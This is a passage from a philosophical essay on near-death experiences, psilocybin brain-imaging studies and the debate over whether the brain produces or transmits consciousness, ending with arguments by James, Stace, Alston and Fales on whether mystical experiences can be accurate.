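Mays and Mays also object to the appeal to future science, which Karl Popper called "promissory materialism" because it promises a physical explanation instead of giving one. The objection is fair against anyone who uses the promise as evidence for physicalism. Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer use it just to challenge the weaker argument's premise that new mechanisms are unlikely, and for that they need only point out that nobody is in a position to know this. A similar complaint applies to Mays and Mays, who hope that neuroscience will one day show how the mind interacts with dendrites.

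Both sides have also appealed to how NDEs feel and how they change people. Mays and Mays cite four studies in which memories of NDEs were more vivid than memories of imagined events, and in some respects more vivid than memories of real ones. Brissey, in *Near-Death Experiencers’ Beliefs and Aftereffects*, argues that Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin can't properly account for the lasting changes that follow NDEs. But induced experiences can also be vivid and have lasting effects. Eric, for example, said that the memory of his LSD trip would stay with him forever. So neither vividness nor lasting effects can show that an experience didn't come from the brain.

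### If a patient saw the hidden picture

Researchers have tried to get better evidence than anecdotes by placing pictures or signs near the ceiling, where a patient in bed can't see them. No patient has yet reported one. Van Lommel attributes this to inattentional blindness, the well-established tendency to miss something in plain view while attending to something else. He says people watching doctors try to restart their heart are too astonished to look at a picture or sign.

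This could well be true of any one patient, but it is harder to reconcile with the serial number and the quarter, which were both small, irrelevant things on top of tall equipment. If patients sometimes notice things like that, they should sometimes notice a planted card.

Mays and Mays say that a correct report, made while recordings showed no brain activity, would confirm that the mind can separate from the body, but that a failure would not disprove it. This is strictly right, but if success would make the theory more probable, failure must make it at least slightly less probable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a patient who really floated near the ceiling would have a 20% chance of noticing and reporting the picture, and that a patient who did not would have a one in a thousand chance of reporting it correctly. One failure would lower the probability of separation from 50%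 to about 44%, and ten would lower it to about 10%.

However, hardly any patients have had a chance to identify a picture. Mays and Mays report that in the first four years of AWARE, the forerunner of AWARE-II, there were more than 2,000 cardiac arrests, but only one patient had memories of sights and sounds that researchers could check, and his room had no picture. The lack of success so far is therefore weak evidence against separation.

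A success would be far more informative. With the same numbers, a sceptic who gave separation a 1% chance would have to raise it to about 67% after a single correct report. But this depends on there being only a one in a thousand chance of a correct report without separation. If there were a one in 20 chance that a member of staff had seen the picture and mentioned it, or that someone had mixed up the records, the sceptic's estimate would rise only to about 4%. So nobody in the room should know what the picture is, and a second success at another hospital would be stronger evidence than more detail about the first.

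A well-controlled success would rule out the explanation that Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer give for the dentures, because a patient can't feel or hear a picture on a shelf. If the picture changed every minute and the EEG was flat when the right one appeared, the success would also show that the patient got the information when the brain seemed unable to take it in.

A success would not automatically refute physicalism. Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer point out that van Lommel compares consciousness to electromagnetic waves, which are physical. Mays and Mays describe the mind as an energetic region of space that acts on neurons, and call their theory both physical and non-physical. Some physicalists might respond by looking for an unknown sense or field. But they could no longer explain that patient's experience by pointing out that current in the temporoparietal junction also makes people feel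 they are on the ceiling, because that would explain the feeling but not how the patient knew about the picture.

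## Whether the brain produces consciousness or transmits it

In *Human Immortality*, a lecture published in 1898, William James accepted that every experience depends on the brain but denied that the brain must therefore produce it. On his transmission theory, electrodes and drugs change what people experience by changing what the brain lets through.

### James's three kinds of function

James asked his audience to take it as established that thought is a function of the brain. Physiologists had already linked sight, hearing and speech to different parts of the cortex, and he did not dispute their findings. His point was that "function" can mean several things:

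- Productive function: a kettle produces steam, and a waterfall produces power.
- Permissive function: the trigger of a crossbow doesn't supply the force of the shot. It removes an obstacle, and the bow springs back by itself.
- Transmissive function: a prism bends light that comes from somewhere else. The keys of an organ let air into one pipe or another, but they don't make the air.

Someone who knew only that an organ's music changed with the keys couldn't tell whether the keys produced the air or let it through. James thought physiologists were in the same position. They had shown that consciousness varies with brain activity, but their evidence didn't settle whether the brain produces consciousness or transmits it. On the transmission theory, a wider consciousness already exists and each brain lets through a limited part of it. When the brain dies, that person's stream of consciousness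 vanishes from this world, but its source remains.

James also denied that production is easier to understand than transmission. We can picture how a kettle makes steam, because heat and steam both involve moving molecules, but nobody can picture how moving molecules make a feeling. This is a fair reply to anyone who finds transmission uniquely mysterious, but it shows only that the two theories are equally hard to understand. Transmission also has an unexplained step, from a brain state to a limited consciousness, and it adds a source of consciousness that nobody has observed. James thought the addition worthwhile because it could explain premonitions, apparitions and mediums' knowledge, some of which he accepted as facts. Without them, his case for preferring transmission is much weaker.

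### From a prism to a reducing valve

The French philosopher Henri Bergson had proposed something similar about memory in 1896. He thought the brain selects the memories that are useful for action, so brain damage interrupts their use without erasing them. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad later recommended taking Bergson's theory more seriously, and Aldous Huxley quoted Broad in *The Doors of Perception* (1954), which he wrote after taking mescaline. Huxley described the brain as a "reducing valve" that admits from a "Mind at Large" only what people need for survival. *Irreducible Mind* (2007), by the psychologist Edward Kelly and others, revived this tradition.

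The theory changed between James and Huxley. James supposed that the barrier is lowest "when the brain is in full activity" and that very little gets through in heavy sleep. Huxley thought that the brain's normal activity keeps things out, so disturbing it should let more in. Modern defenders mostly follow Huxley, and they can interpret nearly every induced experience this way. They can say that psilocybin opens the valve, that electrical current in the temporoparietal junction or the insula disables part of it, and that fainting briefly stops it from working.

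Kastrup (2012) argues that some of the richest experiences people have result from damage to the brain or a reduction in its blood supply. His examples are experiences brought on by breathing techniques, pilots' blackouts and initiation ordeals, and feelings of transcendence after brain surgery. But deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma also reduce brain activity, and people usually report little or nothing afterwards. In the Liège fainting study, near-death-like experiences came with more complex brain activity than a simple faint did. Kastrup needs a case in which people stay awake, report a richer experience and have measurably less brain activity, and he thinks psychedelics provide one.

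### The psilocybin scans of 2012

Carhart-Harris, Erritzoe and colleagues (2012), in *Neural correlates of the psychedelic state as determined by fMRI studies*, measured blood flow in the brain under psilocybin. According to *The entropic brain*, a later paper from the same team, 15 volunteers received a 2-milligram injection over one minute while lying in a scanner. The effects began within seconds. Blood flow fell in the thalamus and in several regions of the cortex that connect many others, and it did not rise anywhere. Using a different kind of scan, the team found the same pattern in another 15 people.

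Many neuroscientists had expected the opposite. In Scientific American's *This is Your Brain on Drugs*, Christof Koch wrote that it was "utterly unclear" why a more fragmented brain should have mind-expanding experiences.

Kastrup (2016), in *What Neuroimaging of the Psychedelic State Tells Us about the Mind-Body Problem*, turned this surprise into an argument:

1. A richer experience contains more information, because the person can tell more qualities apart and the qualities change more often.
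2. If physicalism is true, an experience consists of activity in certain parts of the brain, so those parts must contain the extra information.
3. More information requires more changes of state, or more frequent ones, and these use energy.
4. So activity in those parts must rise during a psychedelic experience, even if total brain activity falls.
5. The scans show no such rise.

Kastrup considers two replies a physicalist could make. The scanner might be too coarse to detect a rise in activity hidden beneath a larger fall, but he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if this happened everywhere. Or the brain might produce a "trip" unconsciously all the time, and the drug might make it conscious. He finds this wasteful, and adds that scans can detect someone dreaming of a bronze statue, which they shouldn't be able to do if a far richer trip were always running. He acknowledges that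 the results don't refute physicalism by themselves.

The third step is the weakest. If one coin toss each second turns four lamps all on or all off, they carry one bit of information a second, and on average two lamps change and two are lit. If each lamp is instead lit at random a quarter of the time, independently of the others, together they carry about 3.2 bits a second, although on average only 1.5 lamps change and only one is lit. Similarly, if a psychedelic makes neurons act more independently, a physicalist can expect a richer experience without any rise in energy use. *Restructuring consciousness*, a paper on the psychedelic state and integrated information theory, makes the related point that, according to that theory, an inactive neuron can be as informative as an active one.

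The first step is also doubtful for mystical experiences. Kastrup supports it partly with the finding that 67% of volunteers in a Johns Hopkins trial ranked their psilocybin session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives. But an experience can be significant without containing much information. A two-word message that a missing child is safe may matter more to a parent than anything else they ever read. Stace's introvertive experiences, which have no sensory content, may contain less information by Kastrup's own definition than watching fireworks does. Kastrup's argument applies better to the elaborate visions people have on DMT.

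### Whether brain activity really falls

The neuroscientist Anil Seth and five colleagues replied to Kastrup and Kelly in Scientific American that the early reports of reduced blood flow had not been well replicated (*What Psychedelic Research Can and Cannot Tell Us about Consciousness*). That objection is less convincing now, because *Psilocybin-induced changes in cerebral blood flow* (Rieser, Gubser and colleagues, 2023) combined scans of 70 people who had taken psilocybin by mouth and again found reductions in absolute blood flow and no increases. Results from other measurements are more mixed.

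| What researchers measured | Drug | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute blood flow, 15 people | Psilocybin, injected | Fell in connecting regions, rose nowhere |
| Absolute blood flow, 70 people | Psilocybin, by mouth | Fell in several regions, rose nowhere |
| Absolute blood flow | LSD, injected | Rose in the visual cortex |
| Glucose use | Psilocybin | Rose, mainly in frontal regions |
| Magnetic fields from the cortex | Psilocybin and LSD | Brain rhythms became weaker |

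Rieser and colleagues also found that *relative* blood flow rose in the hippocampus and part of the frontal cortex. This finding gives physicalists little support, because relative flow is a region's flow divided by the brain's average. If the average falls by 10% and one region's flow falls by only 5%, that region's relative flow rises by about 6% even though the region is getting less blood.

The glucose results are harder for Kastrup to explain. He writes in *Brain noise doesn't explain consciousness* that psychedelics increase activity nowhere in the brain beyond measurement error. But the glucose studies found increases, and so did the LSD scans, as his own 2016 paper acknowledges. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* suggests that the glucose and blood-flow results may differ because glucose scans average activity over a much longer period. That might reconcile the results,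 but it wouldn't show which better reflects the activity behind the experience.

Blood flow is also only an indirect measure of neural activity, and a drug can change it by acting on the blood vessels themselves. Kastrup therefore gives more weight to magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields that neurons create. One neuron's field is too weak to detect outside the head, so MEG picks up only large groups of neurons acting in step. A rhythm may weaken because these neurons have fallen out of step, without their becoming less active.

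Some evidence supports this interpretation. The review *Psilocybin for Treating Psychiatric Disorders* describes a study of 15 men in which psilocybin weakened rhythms across the association cortex, which combines information from different senses. The researchers' model linked the loss of synchrony in one region to neurons that had become *more* excitable. According to *Restructuring consciousness*, these neurons appear to lie deep in the cortex and mostly inhibit others, so activating them could reduce activity overall. This is inferred from a model, since nobody recorded from the volunteers' individual neurons.

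### More varied signals and a filter made of neurons

Seth and his colleagues mainly use a different measurement, the diversity of brain signals. They calculate it with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how far a computer can compress a recording. A computer can shorten "01010101" to "01 four times", but it can't shorten an irregular sequence much. Diversity falls in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. It rose above its ordinary waking level with psilocybin, LSD and ketamine.

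In Scientific American's *Misreporting and Confirmation Bias in Psychedelic Research*, Kastrup and Kelly object that these increases are tiny compared with the reductions in sleep and anaesthesia, and that randomness can't explain an experience that people find highly structured and meaningful. Seth's team answers that the sizes are hard to compare because the sleep and anaesthesia results came from different recording methods, and that small changes in brain dynamics can have large effects. The team also denies having said that randomness explains the experience. They think greater diversity indicates a wider range of brain states, which could underlie features such as blended senses or the loss of the ordinary self.

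Kastrup and Kelly are right that diversity alone doesn't explain much, since television static is extremely diverse and nobody finds it profound. But they argued that nothing in the brain increases enough to match the experience, and measures other than diversity also increase. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect*, a 2025 review, lists studies in which psilocybin increased coordination across the whole brain. In one, a highly connected pattern of brain activity with a weak overall signal was associated with feelings of boundlessness. In another, as blood levels of the drug rose, a brain-wide pattern became more common and a pattern centred on the frontal and parietal lobes became less common.

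These results are compatible with the loss of synchrony in the MEG study, because MEG recorded fast rhythms within regions, whereas the scans compared slow changes in blood oxygen between regions. Two regions can also appear coordinated in a scan without exchanging information, since something else could be driving both.

Carhart-Harris and his colleagues themselves suggested in 2012 that less activity in connecting regions allows "unconstrained cognition". If these regions normally restrain others, reducing their activity should let the others interact more freely. The thalamus, which helps gate sensory signals, may play a similar role, and *Bridging the Gap?* reviews evidence that psychedelics alter this gating. Picard's account of ecstasy also involves a loss of restraint. She thinks current in the insula suppresses a signal that would normally cause doubt.

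So physicalists can accept a reducing valve too, but they disagree with Huxley about what it holds back. They think it holds back sensations, memories and associations from elsewhere in the brain. Kastrup and Kelly think it holds back a larger mind, and they say this broader model also covers transformative experiences whose physiology has little in common with a psychedelic state. But a drop in activity at the valve can't show what the valve was holding back.

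Seth and his colleagues go further and call such studies "entirely irrelevant" to the metaphysical question. That is too strong, because physicalists would have something serious to explain if brain activity fell and became less diverse and less coordinated while people reported ever more detailed experiences, though the existing results don't show this.

### What brain damage takes away

If the brain only filters a larger mind, one might expect brain damage to free that mind. *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated* (Gennaro and Fishman, 2015) points out that damage almost always takes something away, and often something very specific. People with one kind of injury can see faces but can't recognize them. Others can see stationary objects but not movement, or understand speech but not recognize a familiar voice. Damage to the hippocampus can prevent someone from forming new memories.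 People with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex are more inclined to judge attempted murder acceptable.

In another example, from Augustine and Fishman, damage to one small area on the left side of the brain can leave a person unable to name tools but still able to name other things (Secular Frontier, *The Myth of an Afterlife Chapter 10*, 2022).

Defenders of transmission often compare the brain to a television. According to a reply to Augustine on the website survivalafterdeath.info, a faulty component can affect which channels the set receives, but this doesn't mean that the set produces the programmes. The comparison works for a general loss, such as coma, but less well for a specific one, such as the loss of the names of tools. A broken television may lose its colour or sound, but the fault doesn't leave every character in a drama unable to say "hammer". To explain such specific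 losses, the receiver would need separate components for faces, voices, moral judgement and the names of tools, and it would then contain much of what the programme was supposed to supply.

Broad was interested in Bergson's theory, but in 1925 he had criticized the simplest version of this idea. He imagined a cheerful, kind man who becomes morose and homicidal after a head injury. If the injury affected only the expression of his mind, he would still be kind, and his damaged brain would be making him express that kindness by attacking people. Memory raises a similar problem, because a patient who recovers lost memories doesn't feel that they knew everything all along but couldn't say it. Broad concluded that such a theory leaves something too abstract to be called a mind.

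His criticism defeats the view that a complete human mind sits undamaged behind the brain. James can avoid it because he thought the brain shapes consciousness itself and not just its expression, as pressing different keys changes the music. But this leads to another problem, which James raised himself. If the brain supplies a person's particular limits and tendencies, would whatever returned to the source still be that person? A theory that keeps memories safe from brain damage needs a copy of them somewhere else, and Augustine and Fishman say there is no evidence of one.

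The philosophers J. M. E. McTaggart and Stephen Braude offer another reply, which Gennaro and Fishman discuss. McTaggart suggested that the mind may need a brain only while it has a body, because the body imposes that limitation. Braude compares the mind to a laptop in a docking station, which gains some abilities from the connection but is also exposed to power surges that wouldn't affect it on battery power. Gennaro and Fishman answer that we know laptops have batteries because we have seen them run unplugged, while nobody has shown that minds have another source of power. The analogy shows that dependence during life doesn't strictly imply dependence after death, but it gives no reason to think that the mind can work without a brain.

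### Predicting the same facts

The parapsychologist John Palmer, whom Secular Frontier quotes, has never understood why materialists cite links between brain and behaviour as evidence against dualism, since he thinks dualists predict them just as much. Augustine replies that defenders of any theory can "predict" its rival's evidence by adding enough assumptions. He imagines two trays, one labelled "minds require brains to exist" and the other "minds do not require brains to exist", and a bowl of paper strips with facts such as "minds mature as brains mature". He thinks anyone who honestly sorted the strips by which label makes each fact more expected would put them all in the first tray.

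The exercise works against the bare claim that minds don't need brains, but it is less decisive against James, whose theory accepted from the start that the mind depends on the brain. But James wrote when scientists already knew a good deal about brain damage and localization, so he designed his theory to fit facts that people would have expected from the production theory anyway. Evidence can favour one theory without excluding the other, as Augustine argues in Secular Frontier's *Augustine vs Nahm*. That is a reasonable answer to James, who had shown only that transmission remains possible.

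Combining James's version with Huxley's creates a more serious difficulty. If a stroke removes an ability, defenders can say that the receiver is broken. If brain surgery makes someone feel more spiritual, they can say that the filter is open. They can also say that current that excites the temporoparietal junction jams the filter, and that current that suppresses it switches the filter off. James quotes the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, who wrote that no evidence in favour of materialism could affect this kind of explanation. Schiller meant this as a strength, but if no such evidence can count against a theory, it can't support the theory either.

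Gennaro and Fishman conclude too quickly, though, that a filter theory must predict better abilities after brain damage. Smashing a camera lens lets in more light but ruins the picture. A brain might contain some parts that restrict consciousness and others that give it form, so damage would enrich or impoverish experience depending on which kind it affected. Defenders could test this if they said beforehand which parts do which job. They would also have to explain how their prediction differed from that of a physicalist who thinks some brain regions inhibit others.

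Physicalists should also make their predictions in advance. Many expected psychedelics to increase brain activity, and turned to measures of its diversity and connectivity after scans showed a decrease. These newer measures are reasonable, but they would be better evidence if researchers used them to predict how rich a volunteer's experience was before reading the volunteer's report.

### Whether stimulation could tell the theories apart

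The answer depends on where the content of experience comes from. A prism determines which colours emerge from the same white light, whereas a television set receives its programme from outside, so the programme changes even if nobody touches the controls. James compares the brain to a prism and a pipe organ to explain ordinary thought, but he says that mediums' knowledge exists "ready-made" beyond the brain, which is closer to a television broadcast.

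| Possible finding | Brain produces experience | Brain works like a prism | Brain works like a television |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same brain state always brings the same experience | Expected | Expected | Not expected, unless the broadcast never changes |
| A memory returns after the tissue that stored it is gone, and nothing in the brain has replaced it | Not expected | Not expected | Possible |
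| Someone knows a fact that never reached them through the senses or by inference | Not expected | Not expected | Possible |
| Experience becomes richer while activity, diversity and coordination all fall | Not expected | Possible if the affected parts restrict consciousness | Possible if the affected parts restrict consciousness |

Direct electrical stimulation is mainly relevant to the top row of the table. In the Antwerp and Geneva patients, current at the same site repeatedly brought back the same experience. This is slight evidence against a broadcast that changes over time, though a defender of the transmission view could say that the electrode tuned the brain to the same channel each time.

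Researchers could make the test stricter by recording the brain in detail during many stimulations and trying to predict from the recordings alone what each patient would report. The better they could predict small differences between reports, the less a broadcast from outside the brain could be contributing. Poor predictions would be much harder to interpret, because the recordings might have missed relevant brain activity.

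No stimulation result could distinguish the theory that the brain produces consciousness from the prism version of the transmission theory, because both imply that the state of the brain determines the experience. A physicalist can still object that the prism version adds a source of consciousness without predicting anything new about the effects of stimulation.

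## Whether an experience with a known brain cause can still be accurate

Whether an experience is accurate is a separate question from whether physicalism is true, and a person who has felt at one with the universe may care more about whether the universe really is one. Some physicalists think the self is an illusion that the brain creates. If psilocybin makes someone feel that they have no separate self, these physicalists could call the feeling accurate even though a drug caused it. And even if dualism is true, a patient who feels that she is floating under the ceiling because of an electric current could be mistaken about where her non-physical mind is.

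Some experiences seem to reveal something that physicalism denies. If a man feels during a cardiac arrest that his mind can exist without a body, physicalism implies that he is wrong. But many mystical experiences have vaguer content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an experience of unity without any sensory content is compatible with a personal God, an impersonal ground of all being, a multitude of separate souls, or nothing beyond nature.

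### Medical materialism

In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), William James attacked "medical materialism", his term for dismissing religious ideas by pointing to a bodily cause. A medical materialist dismisses St Paul's vision on the road to Damascus as an epileptic discharge in the visual part of the brain, and St Teresa of Avila as a hysteric. George Fox, who founded the Quakers, once took off his shoes in winter because he believed God had commanded it, and walked through Lichfield shouting "Wo to the bloody city". James agreed that Fox's nervous constitution was badly disordered, but thought it impossible to overpraise the religion Fox founded.

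James's argument separates how a belief arose from what it is worth. He assumed that every state of mind, including belief in a scientific theory or in atheism, has a bodily cause. If a bodily cause were enough to discredit a belief, medical materialists would have to give up their own beliefs. People don't try to refute a chemist's claims by examining the chemist's nerves, and James wanted them to judge religious opinions by testing them too. He proposed three criteria: how illuminating the opinions feel, how well they fit with everything else we accept, and whether they help people live well.

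This is a good answer to anyone who argues that a vision must be false because the brain caused it. But James allowed that a bodily cause could count against a belief if we already had a theory connecting that kind of cause with poor judgement. We have such theories for some causes. Alcohol is known to cause double vision, so a drunk man who sees two lamp posts should doubt the second. James also wrote that if feeling good could decide the matter, drunkenness would be "the supremely valid human experience".

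According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bertrand Russell equated a vision of heaven brought on by fasting with the snakes a heavy drinker sees, since both people are in an abnormal physical condition. C. D. Broad replied that a person might need to be slightly "cracked" to have peepholes into a world beyond the senses. Broad is right that an abnormal state could in principle reveal something, but this is no reason to think any particular one does.

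### Stace's principle of causal indifference

Under Stace's principle of causal indifference, if two people's experiences are entirely alike in character, as far as anyone can tell from their descriptions, a difference in their causes is no reason to call one genuine and the other not. He used this principle to answer someone who, after years of fasting and prayer, denies that a neighbour who swallowed a pill has had a "genuine" mystical experience. His example was Jakob Boehme, whose second great illumination reportedly came from gazing at a polished disc. That is as lowly a cause as a drug, yet Stace believed nobody would deny that Boehme was a genuine mystic.

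In Stace's principle, calling two experiences "genuine" means that they belong to the same kind, not that they are accurate. Two identical nightmares are both genuine nightmares, whether or not what they depict is true. The principle would therefore hold even if every mystical experience were an illusion.

It also applies only if the experiences are alike. Stace doubted that drugs could induce introvertive mystical experiences, which have no sensory content. Picard still considers psychedelic experiences less "pure" than those of ecstatic seizures, because the high doses that induce them usually also alter vision. Jones (2019), a philosopher who writes on mysticism, accepts that the right dose can often set off a genuine mystical experience. The trials support this view, though a questionnaire can't show that two experiences are alike in every respect.

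Even if two experiences felt exactly the same, they might not both be accurate. A true memory and a false one can feel the same, but the true one is accurate because of its connection to a past event. So someone could accept Stace's principle and still believe that a nun perceived God while a volunteer on psilocybin did not, but they would need a reason other than how the experiences felt.

### Seeing an apple and seeming to see one

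The strongest reply to James and Stace is that if a drug or an electric current brings on the experience whether or not its content is true, having the experience is no reason to believe the content. This reply leaves open whether the experience is accurate. Philosophers call it a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief's cause has nothing to do with whether the belief is true.

Two hypothetical women, Anna and Beth, both seem to see an apple. Anna is looking at one on a table. Beth is blindfolded, and an electrode in her visual cortex gives her an equally vivid experience of an apple, though no real electrode can do this yet. If there happened to be an apple in front of Beth too, her experience would match the world. But if someone took both apples away, Anna would stop seeing hers and Beth would notice no change.

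The numbers below are invented. They start from an even chance that there is an apple on the table.

| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the experience if there is an apple | 99% | 99% |
| Chance of the experience if there is no apple | 1% | 99% |
| Probability of an apple, given the experience | 99% | 50% |

Beth's experience is worthless as evidence because her brain activity doesn't depend on an apple, as Anna's does. Having a cause in the brain can't be the reason, since both experiences have one. In *Naturalistic Explanations of Religious Experience* (2013), the philosopher Kai-Man Kwan makes the same point with a man whose jaundice makes a wall look yellow to him. Explaining his experience by jaundice discredits it because the wall's real colour then plays no part in causing it. Describing the brain activity of a healthy person who sees a yellow wall doesn't discredit that person's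 experience, since the wall may have caused the activity.

In a third case, Clara can't see a faint star until she uses eye drops that widen her pupils. The drops are as much a cause of her experience as the current is of Beth's, but what Clara sees still depends on the star. Someone who trusts psychedelic experiences can accept that psilocybin clearly made the difference in a mystical experience and still say that it works like the drops.

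A friend could check whether Clara is really seeing a star by covering that part of the sky or looking through a telescope. Nobody can remove God, or the unity of all things, to see whether a person given the same dose of psilocybin still has the experience. Without an independent check, that person can't tell whether they are in Beth's position or Clara's.

How much the experience should then count as evidence depends mostly on what a person already thinks about the drug. Suppose psilocybin makes 60% of volunteers feel that everything is one. If it works like Beth's electrode, it will do so whether or not everything is one, but if it works like Clara's drops, it will do so only if everything is one. Someone who gives the eye-drop theory a 10% chance would expect 54% of volunteers to have the feeling even if everything were not one. If they initially thought there was a 50% chance that everything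 is one, having the experience themselves should raise that to only 53%. If they instead gave the eye-drop theory a 50% chance, the experience should raise it to 67%.

The debunking argument therefore depends on the premise that the drug or current works like Beth's electrode, which a believer will dispute. But physicalists have some evidence for it. Psilocybin gave some of the Johns Hopkins volunteers delusions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychedelics can produce false factual beliefs and exaggerate people's biases. If a drug makes people certain of things that turn out to be false, their certainty about things that nobody can check deserves less trust. If Picard's theory of ecstatic seizures is right, it gives a further reason for doubt, because a brain that has lost its signal for error could feel certain of almost anything.

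### Could God act through the brain?

In Peterson and VanArragon's *Contemporary Debates in Philosophy of Religion* (2020), the philosophers William Alston and Evan Fales debate whether people can perceive God. Alston, who defends the view that they can, starts from the principle of credulity, under which it is reasonable to trust an experience unless there is a good reason not to. For example, if I seem to see an elephant in my front yard, I can reasonably believe it is there until I learn that there are no elephants in the area or that my eyes aren't working properly.

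Alston argues that we already give our senses initial trust, because we can't show that they are reliable without using them. The successful predictions they help us make don't provide independent proof, because we use our senses to check those predictions. For example, if we predict that milk will keep longer in a refrigerator, we find out whether it has soured by looking at it, smelling it or tasting it. Alston concludes that it would be arbitrary to deny mystical experience the same initial trust.

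He argues that when a brain cause is found for an experience, it is only the last part of a longer causal chain. Brain activity is the immediate cause of seeing a tree, but the tree caused that activity. Similarly, God could be an earlier cause of a mystical experience. William Wainwright, another defender of mystical experience, suggested that God could act on the brain directly or through some natural means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people would not need a sense organ to perceive God, since a God who is present everywhere would already be present in the brain.

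Kwan applies this to drugs, suggesting that God might have arranged the world so that certain brain states make people aware of him, whatever causes them. Kwan is more doubtful about drug-induced messages, on the grounds that speech is too personal for a chemical to produce reliably. If this is right, a vague sense of God's presence on psilocybin could be accurate, but an apparent detailed instruction from him would be more suspect.

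But something can be in the causal chain behind an experience without being perceived. If God created everything, he is in the chain behind Beth's experience of the apple, yet she is not seeing God. Alston agrees that an object must contribute in the right way for someone to perceive it, but he says we can learn what that way is only by studying cases we already accept as perception, as we did with sight and hearing. A critic who accepts no case of perceiving God therefore can't say that God fails to contribute in the right way. By the same reasoning, Alston admits, he can't say that God does.

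Alston also thought that researchers couldn't induce mystical experiences at will, and that drug-induced ones might be too different from spontaneous ones to tell us much about them. The psilocybin trials have made this view much harder to defend. Anyone who still sets drug cases aside needs to find a difference in the experiences themselves, since by Stace's principle a difference in cause is not enough.

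### Fales's case against perceiving God

Fales thinks Alston gives experience too much credit at the start. Any effect can have more than one possible cause, so an experience is good evidence only if people can cross-check what caused it. His example in Peterson and VanArragon is a skinned cat on a lawn. The body alone doesn't show who skinned the cat or how, but an investigator can test a knife for cat's blood, look for fingerprints and question witnesses. Fales argues that we do something similar in ordinary perception without noticing. We see a refrigerator from several angles, touch it and find that it stays where it is, and this rules out other explanations of what we saw.

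*The Spiritual Brain* (2021) notes that scientists can trace how light carries information from a bird to the eye and on to the brain. Nobody has traced a comparable path from God to the brain activity in a mystical experience.

Fales also offers his own two-part explanation. The first part comes from the anthropologist I. M. Lewis, who thought that mystical claims give people at the margins of society a way to demand justice and help ambitious people justify becoming leaders. Fales tested this theory on St Teresa in *Scientific Explanations of Mystical Experiences, Part I* (1996), choosing her partly because so much is known about her life. But the theory does little to explain experiences that people never tell anyone about, or how social circumstances could bring an experience on. To fill these gaps, Fales adds a second part, which is that very small seizures occur in the temporal lobes.

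Alston replies that Lewis studied mainly possession cults, and that many people who seem to perceive God are not in a trance. The seizure theory also looks weaker now, since ecstatic seizures seem to depend on the insula and few people with temporal lobe epilepsy have religious experiences. But Fales's general argument doesn't depend on either theory. The psilocybin trials are much better evidence that a natural cause can bring on mystical experience than he had when he first made the argument.

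Fales thinks it is too easy to add God to a natural explanation. If a car's radiator cracks on a cold night, nobody knows exactly how strong the metal was, so someone could claim that God helped crack it as a punishment. Most people ignore such a claim because nothing limits when or how God might act, so it predicts nothing. The claim that God was involved in a seizure or a dose of psilocybin has the same weakness unless its defenders can say what his involvement would change.

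Conflicts between mystical reports are another problem. Christians report encountering Jesus, while Hindus of one school report encountering Brahman, an ultimate reality that is not a person. Ultimate reality can't be both personal and impersonal, so many mystics must be wrong about the details even if all of them perceive something real. Alston avoids some of the conflict by using "God" for any supreme reality, but people then learn much less from the experience.

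Mystics have long had their own tests. St Teresa asked whether an experience had good effects, whether the memory stayed vivid, whether it agreed with scripture and whether her confessor approved. Fales objects that these tests help only if we already know that nothing except God could produce a vivid experience with good effects. He thinks successful prophecy would be a real test, provided that it met five conditions:

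- The event was unlikely.
- The prophet and their followers couldn't bring it about themselves.
- Someone recorded the prophecy beforehand.
- The prophecy was too specific to fit many different outcomes.
- People outside the prophet's tradition confirmed the event.

He knows of no prophecy that clearly meets all five. The hidden pictures in hospital rooms are a similar test for near-death experiences (NDEs), since a patient either identifies the picture or doesn't. The feeling that all things are one doesn't yield a prediction that can be checked in this way.

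Alston calls the demand for cross-checks "epistemic imperialism", because it means judging one source of belief by the standards of another. If I say I feel excited, nobody can check by seeing whether other people in the room feel excited too. Fales answers that when a crime is hard to solve, we admit that we don't know who did it rather than convict people on weaker evidence.

Fales has the stronger argument. My report that I am excited is about my own mind, and a mystic's report that they *felt* united with everything deserves the same trust. But the claim that everything really is united goes beyond the mystic's mind, so the comparison doesn't support it. Alston is right that we use the senses to check the senses, but the senses could have failed those checks, for example if sight and touch had contradicted each other as often as mystics do. Mystics may still be right, but their experiences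 are weak evidence for anyone who doesn't already have reason to trust them.

### When the experience changes what people believe

Many people come away from these experiences with new beliefs. In 2021 Timmermann and colleagues published an online survey of people before and after they used psychedelics. On average, participants moved away from physicalism and towards views such as panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of mind. Most of these changes were still present six months later.

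Other surveys found larger changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites one by Nayak and colleagues in which the share of people who believed in God, a higher power or an ultimate reality rose from 29% to 59%. But the survey recruited people who said that a psychedelic experience had changed their beliefs, so it can't show how often this happens. In another study, Nayak's group followed people from before they took psilocybin until two or three months afterwards. It found little or no change in belief in God or in views such as dualism, though participants became more willing to attribute minds to things such as plants and rocks. Some religious believers have lost their faith after a psychedelic experience.

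Ecstatic seizures can have similar effects. Picard mentions an atheist American physicist who told her he became a Christian after having them. She describes the case in only one sentence, so it isn't clear what persuaded him.

All this shows what persuades people without showing whether their new beliefs are true. If a drug made a hundred mathematicians certain that 17 times 19 is 333, the answer would still be 323. The physicist's training gives his conversion no extra weight unless he used it to test what he had felt. Conversions to physicalism would be no better as evidence. If psilocybin turned every volunteer into a physicalist, dualists could reasonably say that the drug had impaired the volunteers' judgement.

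A change of belief after a drug experience is evidence for the new belief only if the change is more likely when that belief is true than when it is false. Physicalists also have reason to expect such changes, because a drug that weakens a person's sense of being separate from other things could make it seem obvious that mind is everywhere. So even a large and lasting shift away from physicalism would be only weak evidence against it.

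### Do good effects show that an experience was true?

James thought people should judge religious experiences "by their fruits", and he quoted the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who thought the way a person lives was the best evidence of grace. Alston counts inner peace and spiritual growth in favour of an experience's accuracy, and Wainwright counts increased saintliness.

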